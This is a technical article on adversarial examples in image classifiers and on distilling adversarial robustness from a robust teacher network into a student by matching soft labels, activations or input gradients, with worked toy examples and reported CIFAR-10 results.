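# Labels, activations and input gradients as targets for distilling adversarial robustness

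## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and distillation

A neural network that classifies photographs accurately can still misclassify a picture after changes that a person would not notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and a network's ability to keep answering correctly under such changes is its adversarial robustness. Adversarial training is the most dependable way to produce robustness, but it takes several times as much computation as ordinary training and works best in large networks. Distillation reuses an adversarially trained network, the teacher, to train a second network, the student. The student learns to copy the teacher's output probabilities, its internal activations, or the gradient of its output or loss with respect to the input. Most research uses image classifiers, with a smaller body of work on image encoders and language models.

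### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An attacker starts from an image $x$ whose correct class is $y$ and looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the network assign $x+\delta$ to another class. With no limit on $\delta$, the attacker could just swap in a different picture. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget $\epsilon$ and usually require $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, which means that no value in the image may change by more than $\epsilon$.

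The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 integers from 0 to 255. The usual attack budget is 8/255, written as a fraction because papers rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. The attacker can change every value by up to 8, about 3% of the range, so a value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136.

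Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget produces a wrong answer. Nobody can search every possible perturbation, so experimenters run an attack and count the images on which it fails. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on more images. For an undefended network, the difference between the bound and the true value hardly matters, because the bound is already close to zero. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 (a common image classifier, 28 layers deep and ten times the standard width) at 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0%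 robust accuracy.

### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's task as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

$\theta$ is the network's weights and $L$ is its loss, normally the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most at the current weights. The outer minimisation then changes the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. In practice, the training loop replaces each image with its perturbed version and is otherwise unchanged.

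Projected gradient descent (PGD) gives an approximate answer to the inner problem:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the image.
2. Compute the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step $\alpha$, upwards if its derivative is positive and downwards if it is negative.
4. Project the result back: clip any value that has strayed outside the budget or the valid pixel range.
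5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, both on the 0–255 scale. The fast gradient sign method needs less computation because it takes a single step of the full size. At large budgets, however, networks trained with it overfitted to the narrow range of perturbations it generates and showed no robustness to PGD. The multi-step search seemed more reliable. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with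 ordinary training. Its accuracy was 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty.

Small networks gain less from this procedure than large ones. A robust classifier has to separate the boxes of allowed perturbations around the data points, not just the points themselves, so its boundary has to bend more. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by repeatedly doubling the size of a small network. Networks with too little capacity could learn the digits well from clean data, but when trained against PGD they predicted the same class for every image. A milder form of the effect persists at modern scale. RobustBench lists three networks of different sizes, all from one 2021 method that used the same 100 million synthetic images. Their robust accuracies at 8/255 are 58.50% for a PreActResNet-18, 63.38% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for a WideResNet-70-16.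 Their clean accuracy ranges only from 87.35% to 88.74%, so in this comparison the extra size mostly improves robustness, which is a problem for anyone who needs a robust model small enough for a phone.

Most of the extra computation in adversarial training comes from the inner loop. Seven PGD steps plus the weight update need eight forward and backward passes, where ordinary training needs one. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, measured a slowdown of about seven times. Ten steps are now common on CIFAR-10, and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, report that each training iteration with ten steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Adversarially training a new architecture repeats all of this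 computation.

Making a network robust also lowers its clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture and found that the robust models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average.

### Knowledge distillation

Distillation began as a method of compression. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted small networks that would behave like large ones, and trained them on the large network's outputs. A classifier first computes a score for each class, the logit $z_i$. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

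$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and a higher value flattens the distribution. For three classes with logits 8, 4 and 0, the probabilities are roughly 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003 at $T=1$, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $T=4$. The order of the classes stays the same, but the smaller probabilities become large enough to influence training.

The full vector of probabilities is a soft label, which carries more information than the name of the correct class. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good classifier rarely mistakes a BMW for a garbage truck, but it mistakes one for a carrot far less often. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) points out that high probabilities for several classes can also indicate that an image lies close to a decision boundary between them.

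The student usually learns from the teacher and from the true labels at once. Writing $p^{T}$ for the teacher's probabilities at temperature $T$ and $q^{T}$ for the student's, the basic distillation loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p^{T}(x)\,\|\,q^{T}(x)\right) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\left(y,\,q^{1}(x)\right)$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero only when the two agree. The second is the ordinary cross-entropy with the correct class, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the terms. Gradients from the soft labels shrink as $1/T^2$, and the factor $T^2$ compensates for this. Hinton and colleagues used a cross-entropy in the first term too, but for a fixed teacher it differs from the KL divergence only by a constant, so it trains the student in the same way. At very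 high temperatures, minimising the first term amounts to matching the logits by squared error, provided each network's logits are centred on zero.

In an MNIST experiment by Hinton and colleagues, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one, trained alone without regularisation, made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when trained with the large network's soft labels at a temperature of 20. The large network had trained on digits shifted by up to two pixels. The smaller one had seen no shifted digits, but Hinton and colleagues concluded that it had learned some of what the large network learned from them. Robust distillation relies on a similar effect, with adversarial perturbations in place of shifts.

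### Defensive distillation and gradient masking

The first prominent attempt to gain robustness through distillation used a non-robust teacher. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a network on ordinary labels at a high softmax temperature and used it to relabel the training set with soft labels. They then trained a second network of the same architecture on those labels at the same temperature, and set the temperature back to 1 for inference. This procedure, which they called defensive distillation, reduced attack success from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They attributed this to the network being smoother, and reported that the gradients an attacker would follow had shrunk by a factor of up to $10^{30}$.

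The gradients had indeed shrunk, but the network was no harder to fool. A network that trains at a high temperature learns large logits, because the softmax divides them by $T$ before turning them into probabilities. Once the temperature returns to 1 nothing divides them any more, and the probability of the predicted class comes out almost exactly 1. The effect on an attack is visible in the input gradient of the cross-entropy, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out as

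$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If $p_y$ is nearly 1 and every other $p_i$ is nearly 0, all the terms are close to zero, and finite-precision arithmetic rounds them to exactly zero. An attack that follows the gradient then has no direction to move in. But multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change which one is largest, so the larger scale doesn't make the network's decisions more robust. Apparent robustness that comes from gradients being useless to the attack is called gradient masking.

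Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, undid the effect by scaling the softmax inputs back down. With that correction and two other small changes, a standard attack got 96.4% of MNIST images misclassified as a class the attacker chose, while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), also by Carlini and Wagner, introduced three attacks that succeeded every time on both distilled and undistilled networks. These attacks use the logits instead of the softmax output, as *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) explains, so a saturated softmax does not stop them.

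A low success rate for one attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness. PGD can be fooled too, and Croce and Hein traced its failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks that need no tuning by hand:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy with an automatic step size, which halves when progress stalls.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search on a ratio of differences between logits. Any constant that multiplies the logits cancels out of the ratio, which removes the weakness that defensive distillation exploited.
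- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary.
- Square Attack tries out random changes and uses no gradients. For that reason *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) treats it as a safeguard against results inflated by masking.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, and in all but two cases they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Large gaps still occur. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one fast training method scores 51.31% at 8/255 against 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% against AutoAttack. That nine-point gap is larger than the total improvement reported in many papers, so robust accuracies measured with different attacks should not be ranked together.

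AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. On RobustBench, a model with an add-on called MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to the add-on. That puts it below the WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues, which ranks first with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed that network first in June 2026. Training the network took 300 million synthetic images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, a very large number for images 32 pixels wide. Bartoldson and colleagues predict from their scaling laws that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They estimate that humans would also score about 90%, because some perturbed images no longer look like their original class, but this estimate is based on three people from their own team.

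### What the student matches, and on which inputs

Defensive distillation used a teacher that was not robust, so the student had no robustness to learn from it. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) confirmed this with an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 as teacher. A student of the same architecture reached 94.92% clean accuracy but 0.0% accuracy against 20-step PGD. Later methods start with an adversarially trained teacher and fall into three families, depending on whether the student is trained to match labels, activations or input gradients.

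- In label matching, the student reproduces the teacher's soft labels or logits.
- In activation matching, the student reproduces values from inside the teacher, often those of the penultimate layer, just before the logits.
- In gradient matching, the student reproduces how the teacher's output or loss responds to small changes in the input.

The choice of target is separate from the choice of inputs on which the student matches it, though the two are easy to confuse. Training can use clean images, perturbed images or a mixture with any target. Vaishnavi and colleagues match penultimate activations on clean images. Goldblum and colleagues match soft labels on clean images in some experiments. In the method their paper is named after, the student sees a perturbed image and has to reproduce the teacher's output for the clean original. The inputs largely determine how much compute training needs,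 because a student that trains on freshly perturbed images needs the inner maximisation again, whereas one that matches labels or activations on clean images can skip it. If activation matching on clean images does worse than label matching on perturbed ones, a reader cannot tell from that result alone whether the target or the inputs made the difference.

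## What each kind of target tells the student

A classifier assigns logits to every possible image, including all the slightly altered versions an attacker could make of a single photograph. Distillation compares teacher and student only at the training inputs. If those are clean images, the comparison covers only the centre of each box of allowed perturbations, but robustness depends on what the student does in the rest of the box. Whether agreement at the centre extends outwards depends on what the student is trained to match.

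### Numbers per image

For one CIFAR-10 image, a hard label identifies one of ten classes. A soft label contains ten probabilities, of which nine are free because they must sum to 1. Only nine independent differences between the ten logits matter because, as Croce and Hein note, adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the cross-entropy. The penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 provides 512 values, and an input gradient provides 3,072, one for each pixel value.

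An input gradient describes how the network's output changes when the image changes, which is what an attacker exploits. Labels and activations describe the network only at the image itself, however many values they contain, so a target with more values is not automatically better.

Input gradients can also be matched between networks with different architectures. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018) point out in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* that the derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs have the same dimensions in every architecture, because those dimensions depend only on the number of inputs and the number of classes. The number of activations, however, varies by architecture. A WideResNet-28-10 has 640 in its penultimate layer, more than a ResNet-18 has, so a ResNet-18 student can't copy them one for one.

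### The gradient of the loss and the Jacobian of the logits

The term "input gradient" can hide an important difference. The full Jacobian of the logits contains the derivative of each of the ten logits with respect to each of the 3,072 pixel values, or 30,720 numbers per image. It is expensive to compute, and Srinivas and Fleuret replace it in practice with the gradient of a single output, the one for the correct class. Other methods use the gradient of the cross-entropy, which takes one backward pass and has 3,072 entries. The formula for that gradient in the previous section can be rearranged, since the probabilities sum to 1:

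$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

Each difference $z_i - z_y$ is the lead of a wrong class over the correct one, and an attack succeeds when one of these leads becomes positive. The loss gradient is the sum of the gradients of the nine leads, each weighted by the probability of its wrong class. A class with probability 0.0001 therefore hardly contributes, even if its lead would grow very fast under attack.

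The weights add up to only $1-p_y$, which is why the loss gradient vanished in defensive distillation. Two very confident networks can therefore both have loss gradients close to zero, even though their logits change quite differently around the image. The Jacobian of the logits captures this difference.

### A student that matches on clean data and fails under attack

A problem with two classes and two input coordinates is enough to show how the targets differ. The class $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the input is $y(1, 0.1)$, so the clean data are the points $(1, 0.1)$ and $(-1, -0.1)$. The attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.2. Each network has one hidden unit, and its margin (the logit of class $+1$ minus the logit of class $-1$) is twice the value of that unit. The network predicts $+1$ when the margin is positive.

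| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit | $x_1$ | $10\,x_2$ |
| Margin | $2\,x_1$ | $20\,x_2$ |
| Hidden unit at $(1, 0.1)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Margin at $(1, 0.1)$ | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of class $+1$ at $(1, 0.1)$ | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gradient of the margin | $(2, 0)$ | $(0, 20)$ |
| Margin at $(0.8, -0.1)$ | 1.6 | −2 |

Both networks classify every clean input correctly. The teacher relies on the first coordinate, which stays at 0.8 or above whatever the attacker does to the point $(1, 0.1)$. The student relies on the second coordinate, whose sign the attacker can reverse. The teacher therefore has 100% robust accuracy and the student has 0%.

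The student already matches the teacher's soft labels and activations on these clean points, so the matching loss is at its minimum and distilling with either target would not change the student. The predicted classes also agree, so there is no gap in hard labels. The margin gradients, however, are about 20 apart. The loss gradients also differ, but by less. With two classes, the loss gradient at $(1, 0.1)$ is the margin gradient multiplied by $-(1-p_y)$, about $-0.12$, which gives $(-0.24, 0)$ for the teacher and $(0, -2.4)$ for the student.

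More varied data also help the other targets. Suppose the training set also contains the point $(1.5, 0.1)$, again with class $+1$. The teacher's margin there is 3 and the student's is 2. Hard labels still show no gap. Soft labels show a small one, 0.95 against 0.88, because the softmax compresses differences between margins that are both fairly large. The activations, which have not passed through the softmax, show a larger gap, 1.5 against 1.

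In this toy problem, the extra point would be enough to correct the student. If the student's margin has the form $a x_1 + b x_2$, matching the teacher at both points requires $a + 0.1b = 2$ and $1.5a + 0.1b = 3$. The only solution is $a = 2$, $b = 0$, which is the teacher. A deep network has far more freedom. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a one-dimensional curve, where many different students match the teacher's values at a handful of data points but take different values between them.

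They offer two remedies, which turn out to be nearly the same. The student can match the teacher's slopes at the data points, or it can match the teacher's outputs at data points with a little random noise added. For noise $\xi$ with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, and with $T$ and $S$ for the outputs of teacher and student,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\|T(x+\xi) - S(x+\xi)\|^2 \approx \|T(x)-S(x)\|^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_i \|\nabla_x T_i(x) - \nabla_x S_i(x)\|^2$$

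This follows from replacing both networks with their linear approximations around $x$. The terms linear in the noise average to zero, and the quadratic terms leave the gap between the Jacobians. In the example, noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ raises the expected squared gap between the margins at $(1, 0.1)$ from 0 to about 1. Ordinary output targets therefore contain information about gradients when they are computed at inputs away from the data points.

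Random noise is an inefficient way to extract that information from images. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) argues that natural images occupy a thin slice of the space of all images, so most random directions point away from it and are uninformative. It proposes perturbations computed from the teacher's Jacobian instead. Random directions also produce smaller output gaps. If a gradient gap is spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values, changing each value by a fixed amount with random signs typically produces an output gap about 55 times smaller than choosing the signs to maximize it. In the two-coordinate example, the single input $(0.8, -0.1)$ is enough to reveal the difference, because the teacher gives class $+1$ a probability of 0.83 there and the student gives it 0.12.

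### How far agreement at a clean image extends

The example suggests a general rule for the gap between teacher and student at a perturbed image. Let $f_T$ and $f_S$ be their outputs, and write each as a linear approximation around the clean image plus a remainder $r$:

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) + \left(\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\delta + r(\delta)$$

Subtracting the student's equation from the teacher's and applying the triangle inequality gives

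$$\|f_T(x+\delta) - f_S(x+\delta)\| \le \|f_T(x)-f_S(x)\| + \left\|\left(\frac{\partial f_T(x)}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial f_S(x)}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\delta\right\| + \|r_T(\delta)\| + \|r_S(\delta)\|$$

Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, state this bound for $\delta$ small enough that the remainders can be ignored. The gap at $x+\delta$ is then at most the gap at $x$ plus the gradient gap applied to $\delta$. In the toy problem both networks are linear, so the remainders are zero. The gap at $(1, 0.1)$ is 0 and the gradient gap is $(2, -20)$. For $\delta = (-0.2, -0.2)$, the gradient gap contributes $|-0.4 + 4| = 3.6$, the distance between the margins 1.6 and −2.

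Matching soft labels or logits on clean images reduces the gap at $x$. Matching activations does too, if the student's last layer maps them to logits as the teacher's does. Neither target constrains the gradient gap, because a small error in the outputs does not imply a small error in the slopes. For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000\,x_1)$ to a network's margin changes the margin by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. Similarly, *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* (Meidler, Tolkowsky and Zuk, 2026) requires separate bounds on the output error and the Jacobian error of a distilled image generator, and notes that existing convergence results imply neither.

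Even a small gradient gap can matter, because an attacker who may change every pixel value can make the differences add up. In the worst case, they add up to $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values in the gradient gap. With a budget of 8/255 and 3,072 values, an average absolute gap of 0.01 per value can separate the two margins by almost 1.

Lee and colleagues measured the gap at perturbed images. They trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-100, which has the same format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and added a gradient-matching term to the adversarially robust distillation of Goldblum and colleagues. With one of their teachers, the average distance between the student's and teacher's input gradients fell from 0.142 to 0.101. The distance between their outputs fell from 0.285 to 0.153 under attack and from 0.239 to 0.131 under random noise. These results are consistent with the bound,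 but the added term compares outputs at perturbed images, so it reduces the output gap directly as well as through the gradients.

### Two propositions on when robustness carries over

Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, tried to turn this reasoning into a guarantee. Their method, knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment (KDIGA), adds a term to the basic distillation loss that penalizes the distance between the student's and the teacher's loss gradients. They call a classifier $\delta$-robust if no perturbation up to size $\delta$ changes its predicted class on any image in the data set. Proposition 1 states that if the teacher is $\delta$-robust, a perfect student trained with KDIGA is at least $\delta$-robust.

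The proposition rests on two assumptions. A perfect student has a training loss of exactly zero on every image, and both networks are linear across the whole region in which the teacher is robust. The proof then goes in three steps:

1. Zero loss means that student and teacher have the same probabilities and the same loss gradient at each image.
2. From this, Shao and colleagues conclude that every logit has the same gradient in both networks.
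3. Two linear functions with the same value and the same gradient at a point are equal everywhere in the region, so the student inherits the teacher's predictions.

The difficulty is in step 2. The KDIGA loss includes the cross-entropy with the true label, which can be zero only if the correct class has probability exactly 1. All the weights in the loss gradient are then zero, so equal loss gradients give no information about the logits. The proof explicitly requires at least one of those weights to be nonzero, so it contradicts its own assumption. In any case, no network with finite logits reaches a cross-entropy of zero.

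Dropping the cross-entropy term removes this contradiction, but a second problem remains whenever there are more than two classes. The loss gradient is a single weighted combination of the class gradients, and different class gradients can produce the same combination. For example, suppose there are three classes, of which the first is correct, and a single input coordinate $u$, with the image at $u=0$. Let the teacher's logits be $(2, 0, 0)$ everywhere and the student's $(2, 10u, -10u)$. At $u=0$ both networks give the probabilities 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Both loss gradients are zero, the student's because the contributions of the two wrong classes cancel. But at $u=0.25$ the student's logit for the second class is 2.5, so its prediction changes, while the teacher's prediction is the same everywhere. Both networks are linear, so the proposition fails even when its linearity assumption holds.

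A sound version needs a richer target. If the student matches the teacher's probabilities and the gradients of all nine logit differences, and both networks are linear across the budget, then the student makes the teacher's predictions throughout the box around that image. With two classes, there is only one difference to match, so the loss gradient is enough as long as the probability of the correct class is below 1. In the example with two coordinates, matching the loss gradient would force the student's gradient to be $(2, 0)$.

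Proposition 2 makes no assumption about how the student trained or how well it matches. It uses the local linearity measure that Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, had introduced, the largest error of the linear approximation to the loss $\ell$ within the budget:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left|\,\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^{\top}\nabla_x \ell(x)\,\right|$$

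A value of zero means that the loss is exactly linear throughout the box. Qin and colleagues used the measure to show that a perturbation changes a network's own loss by at most $|\delta^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon,x)$. Shao and colleagues apply the same decomposition to two networks at once:

$$|\ell_S(x+\delta) - \ell_T(x+\delta)| \le \gamma_S + \gamma_T + \ell_S(x) + \ell_T(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell_S(x) - \nabla_x\ell_T(x)\|$$

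When the limit is on how much each pixel can change, the norm in the last term has to be the sum of absolute values. The bound is correct, but how useful it is depends on how large its terms are in real networks.

### Real students do not reach zero loss

Even ordinary distillation falls well short of producing a student that perfectly matches its teacher. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton et al., 2021) distilled networks into students of the same architecture, so each student could in principle match its teacher exactly. For LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits, student and teacher chose the same class on more than 99% of the test set when given enough training images. For a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, agreement stayed far below 99%, even with synthetic images added to the training data.

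The student's size could not be the cause of the disagreement. Stanton and colleagues found similar results with another architecture, with larger images and with text. They identify optimisation as a key reason, because the student disagrees with its teacher even on the images used for distillation. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement on test images always stayed below 100%. These experiments concern outputs on clean inputs, which are the easiest thing to match. If a proposition requires every output and every gradient to match exactly, it describes a limit that training does not reach.

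### Real networks are not linear across the budget

The assumption of linearity is partly justified, because a network built from rectified linear units (ReLU, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero) is exactly linear in some region around almost every image. But that region can be smaller than the attacker's budget, so a student can match the teacher's value and gradient at a clean point and still differ from it elsewhere in the box. Suppose that near $(1, 0.1)$ a student's margin is $2x_1 - 100(x_2-0.1)^2$. At the clean point its value is 2 and its gradient is $(2, 0)$, the same as the teacher's, but at $(0.8, -0.1)$ the margin is −2.4.

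Adversarial training tends to remove such bends. Qin and colleagues tracked $\gamma$ while training a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. $\gamma$ was around 10 when the inner maximisation used one or two PGD steps, and around 0.1 with four or more. Lee and colleagues also found that three robust teachers were close to linear under random noise, with a remainder of 1.2% to 1.6% of the output. The assumption is therefore reasonable for a well-trained teacher, but a student that trains only on clean images has had no adversarial training to remove the bends.

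Shao and colleagues measured the terms of their bound on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Their students used MobileNetV2, a small architecture for phones. The teacher was a WideResNet trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and perturbed images.

| How the student trained | $\gamma$ at 4/255 | $\gamma$ at 8/255 | Clean cross-entropy | Distance between loss gradients |
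|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no teacher | 12.41 | 21.69 | 0.364 | 4.099 |
| Soft labels, clean images | 5.96 | 10.29 | 0.218 | 1.958 |
| Soft labels, perturbed images | 1.33 | 3.03 | 0.261 | 0.569 |
| Soft labels and loss gradients, clean images | 2.56 | 4.91 | 0.235 | 0.587 |
| Soft labels on perturbed images, loss gradients on clean ones | 1.08 | 2.42 | 0.228 | 0.339 |
| Soft labels and loss gradients, perturbed images | 1.11 | 2.44 | 0.285 | 0.377 |

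Shao and colleagues take these numbers as support for their theory, because the more robust students have smaller values of $\gamma$ and smaller gradient gaps. The ranking is broadly right, but at these typical values the bound is too loose to guarantee a correct prediction, though individual images may do better. A prediction is certain to be correct when the cross-entropy is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, because the correct class then has a probability above one half. The smallest $\gamma$ in the table is 2.42 at 8/255 and 1.08 even at 4/255, before the other terms of the bound are added.

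Students that matched soft labels on perturbed images had a gradient gap of 0.569, although their loss contains no gradient term. Students that matched loss gradients on clean images had a gap of 0.587. Perturbing the inputs therefore aligned the gradients about as well as matching them directly, and it made the loss more nearly linear, with a $\gamma$ of 3.03 against 4.91 at 8/255. Gradient matching on clean images still halved $\gamma$ relative to ordinary soft-label distillation, even though its loss has no term for linearity.

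*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) gives stronger evidence that controlling the gradient at clean images can have effects well beyond them. It used no teacher and penalised the size of the loss gradient on clean images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A Swin Transformer trained this way reached 51.58% against AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 56.12% for the same architecture with adversarial training. Clean accuracy was about equal, at 77.78% and 77.20% respectively. Another experiment left the size of the gradients alone and encouraged the gradients of the class scores to concentrate on the edges in the image. This gave 35.02%, so the pattern of a gradient matters for robustness as well as its size.

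The success of the gradient penalty depended on the activation function. A ResNet-50 with ReLU reached only 6.82% robust accuracy, and replacing ReLU with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape, raised this to 30.00%. With adversarial training, the same two networks reached 31.60% and 32.64%, so the activation function hardly mattered there. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the failure to abrupt changes in the gradient of a ReLU network, which make the penalty hard to reduce by gradient descent. This is awkward for Proposition 1, because its linearity assumption appeals to ReLU networks, which are linear in patches but have gradients that are hard to control by training.

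### What a match on clean images can guarantee

Matching the teacher's soft labels exactly on clean images guarantees that the student gives the same probabilities on those images, but guarantees nothing about perturbed versions. Matching activations also constrains how the student computes its answer, but the activations can agree on every clean image while the student still depends on features an attacker can reverse. Matching loss gradients constrains how the student's outputs change under a very small perturbation. This determines the change fully when there are two classes, but only a combination of the per-class changes when there are more. Matching the full Jacobian determines the change for every class. That guarantee holds as far from the image as both networks remain linear, a distance that can't be determined from derivatives at the clean image.

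To control the remainder, training has to evaluate the student at other points in the box. Qin and colleagues penalised $\gamma$ itself, which requires searching for the perturbation where the linear approximation is worst. This search needs fewer steps than adversarial training, and they report a fivefold speed-up on ImageNet, but it is still an inner maximisation.

Some robustness can transfer even without a guarantee. The MobileNetV2 that Shao and colleagues trained on clean images with soft labels scored 5.97% against 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, while the same network trained without a teacher scored zero.

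## Matching the teacher's soft labels

Soft labels are the easiest target to obtain, since they take only a single forward pass through the teacher, and the teacher and student need only have the same classes. Matching them on clean images does not guarantee a robust student, but in some experiments the student still gained a good deal of robustness from the teacher. The amount depended on the teacher, the dataset and even the temperature used in the attack. Later methods match soft labels on perturbed images instead, which works more reliably but requires the inner maximisation that matching on clean images avoids.

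### Soft labels on clean images

Goldblum and colleagues distilled an adversarially trained ResNet-18 that had 76.54% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 44.46% accuracy against 20-step PGD. They used a temperature of 30, trained the students only on clean images, and gave the true labels no weight ($\alpha=1$). A ResNet-18 student reached 40.13% robust accuracy, and a much smaller MobileNetV2 reached 38.21%. Students of an ordinarily trained teacher had zero robust accuracy, so the robustness must have come from the robust teacher's labels.

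Other robust teachers passed on much less of their robustness. An adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10 with 45.75% robust accuracy produced a MobileNetV2 with 5.46%. A WideResNet trained with TRADES had 56.61%, and its student had 21.69%. On CIFAR-100, a teacher with 28.36% produced a student with 1.30%.

The student with 5.46% robust accuracy may have been so vulnerable because its training was close to ordinary training. Its clean accuracy was 92.49%, eight points higher than its teacher's, even though its loss contained no true labels. The large teacher had probably fitted its training images so closely that its soft labels on them were almost the true labels. Vaishnavi and colleagues make the related point that a highly accurate teacher's outputs resemble the true labels and so add little information. A student that learns such labels on clean images picks up the same features that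 an attacker can reverse in an ordinarily trained model.

Another experiment by Goldblum and colleagues fits this explanation. They gave the true labels a small weight while distilling the ResNet-18 into MobileNetV2. A weight of 1% raised clean accuracy from 76.86% to 82.93% and cut robust accuracy from 38.21% to 28.36%. At 5%, clean accuracy was 91.58% and robust accuracy was 9.65%.

Varying the training images with random crops and horizontal flips raised a MobileNetV2 student from 32.05% to 38.21%. Training on adversarial examples computed against the teacher gave 38.33%, which is hardly any better, because those perturbations target the teacher's weaknesses and do little to correct the student's.

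### The temperature artefact

Vaishnavi and colleagues repeated the clean-image experiment with a ResNet-50 student. They limited the attacker's change to each image to 1.0 in Euclidean distance, instead of limiting the change to each pixel value. They used AutoPGD, which is also part of AutoAttack, with 50 steps and ten random restarts. The two teachers, a VGG11 (an older and simpler architecture) and a ResNet-18, scored 47.67% and 51.15% against 20 steps of PGD.

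At the usual temperature of 1, the students appeared to have non-trivial robustness, as in the original experiment. Vaishnavi and colleagues then attacked them again with the logits divided by 30, the training temperature. Robust accuracy fell to 20.89% for the VGG11's student and 2.83% for the ResNet-18's. A student makes the same predictions at both temperatures, so the adversarial examples that the first attack missed also fool the unmodified student.

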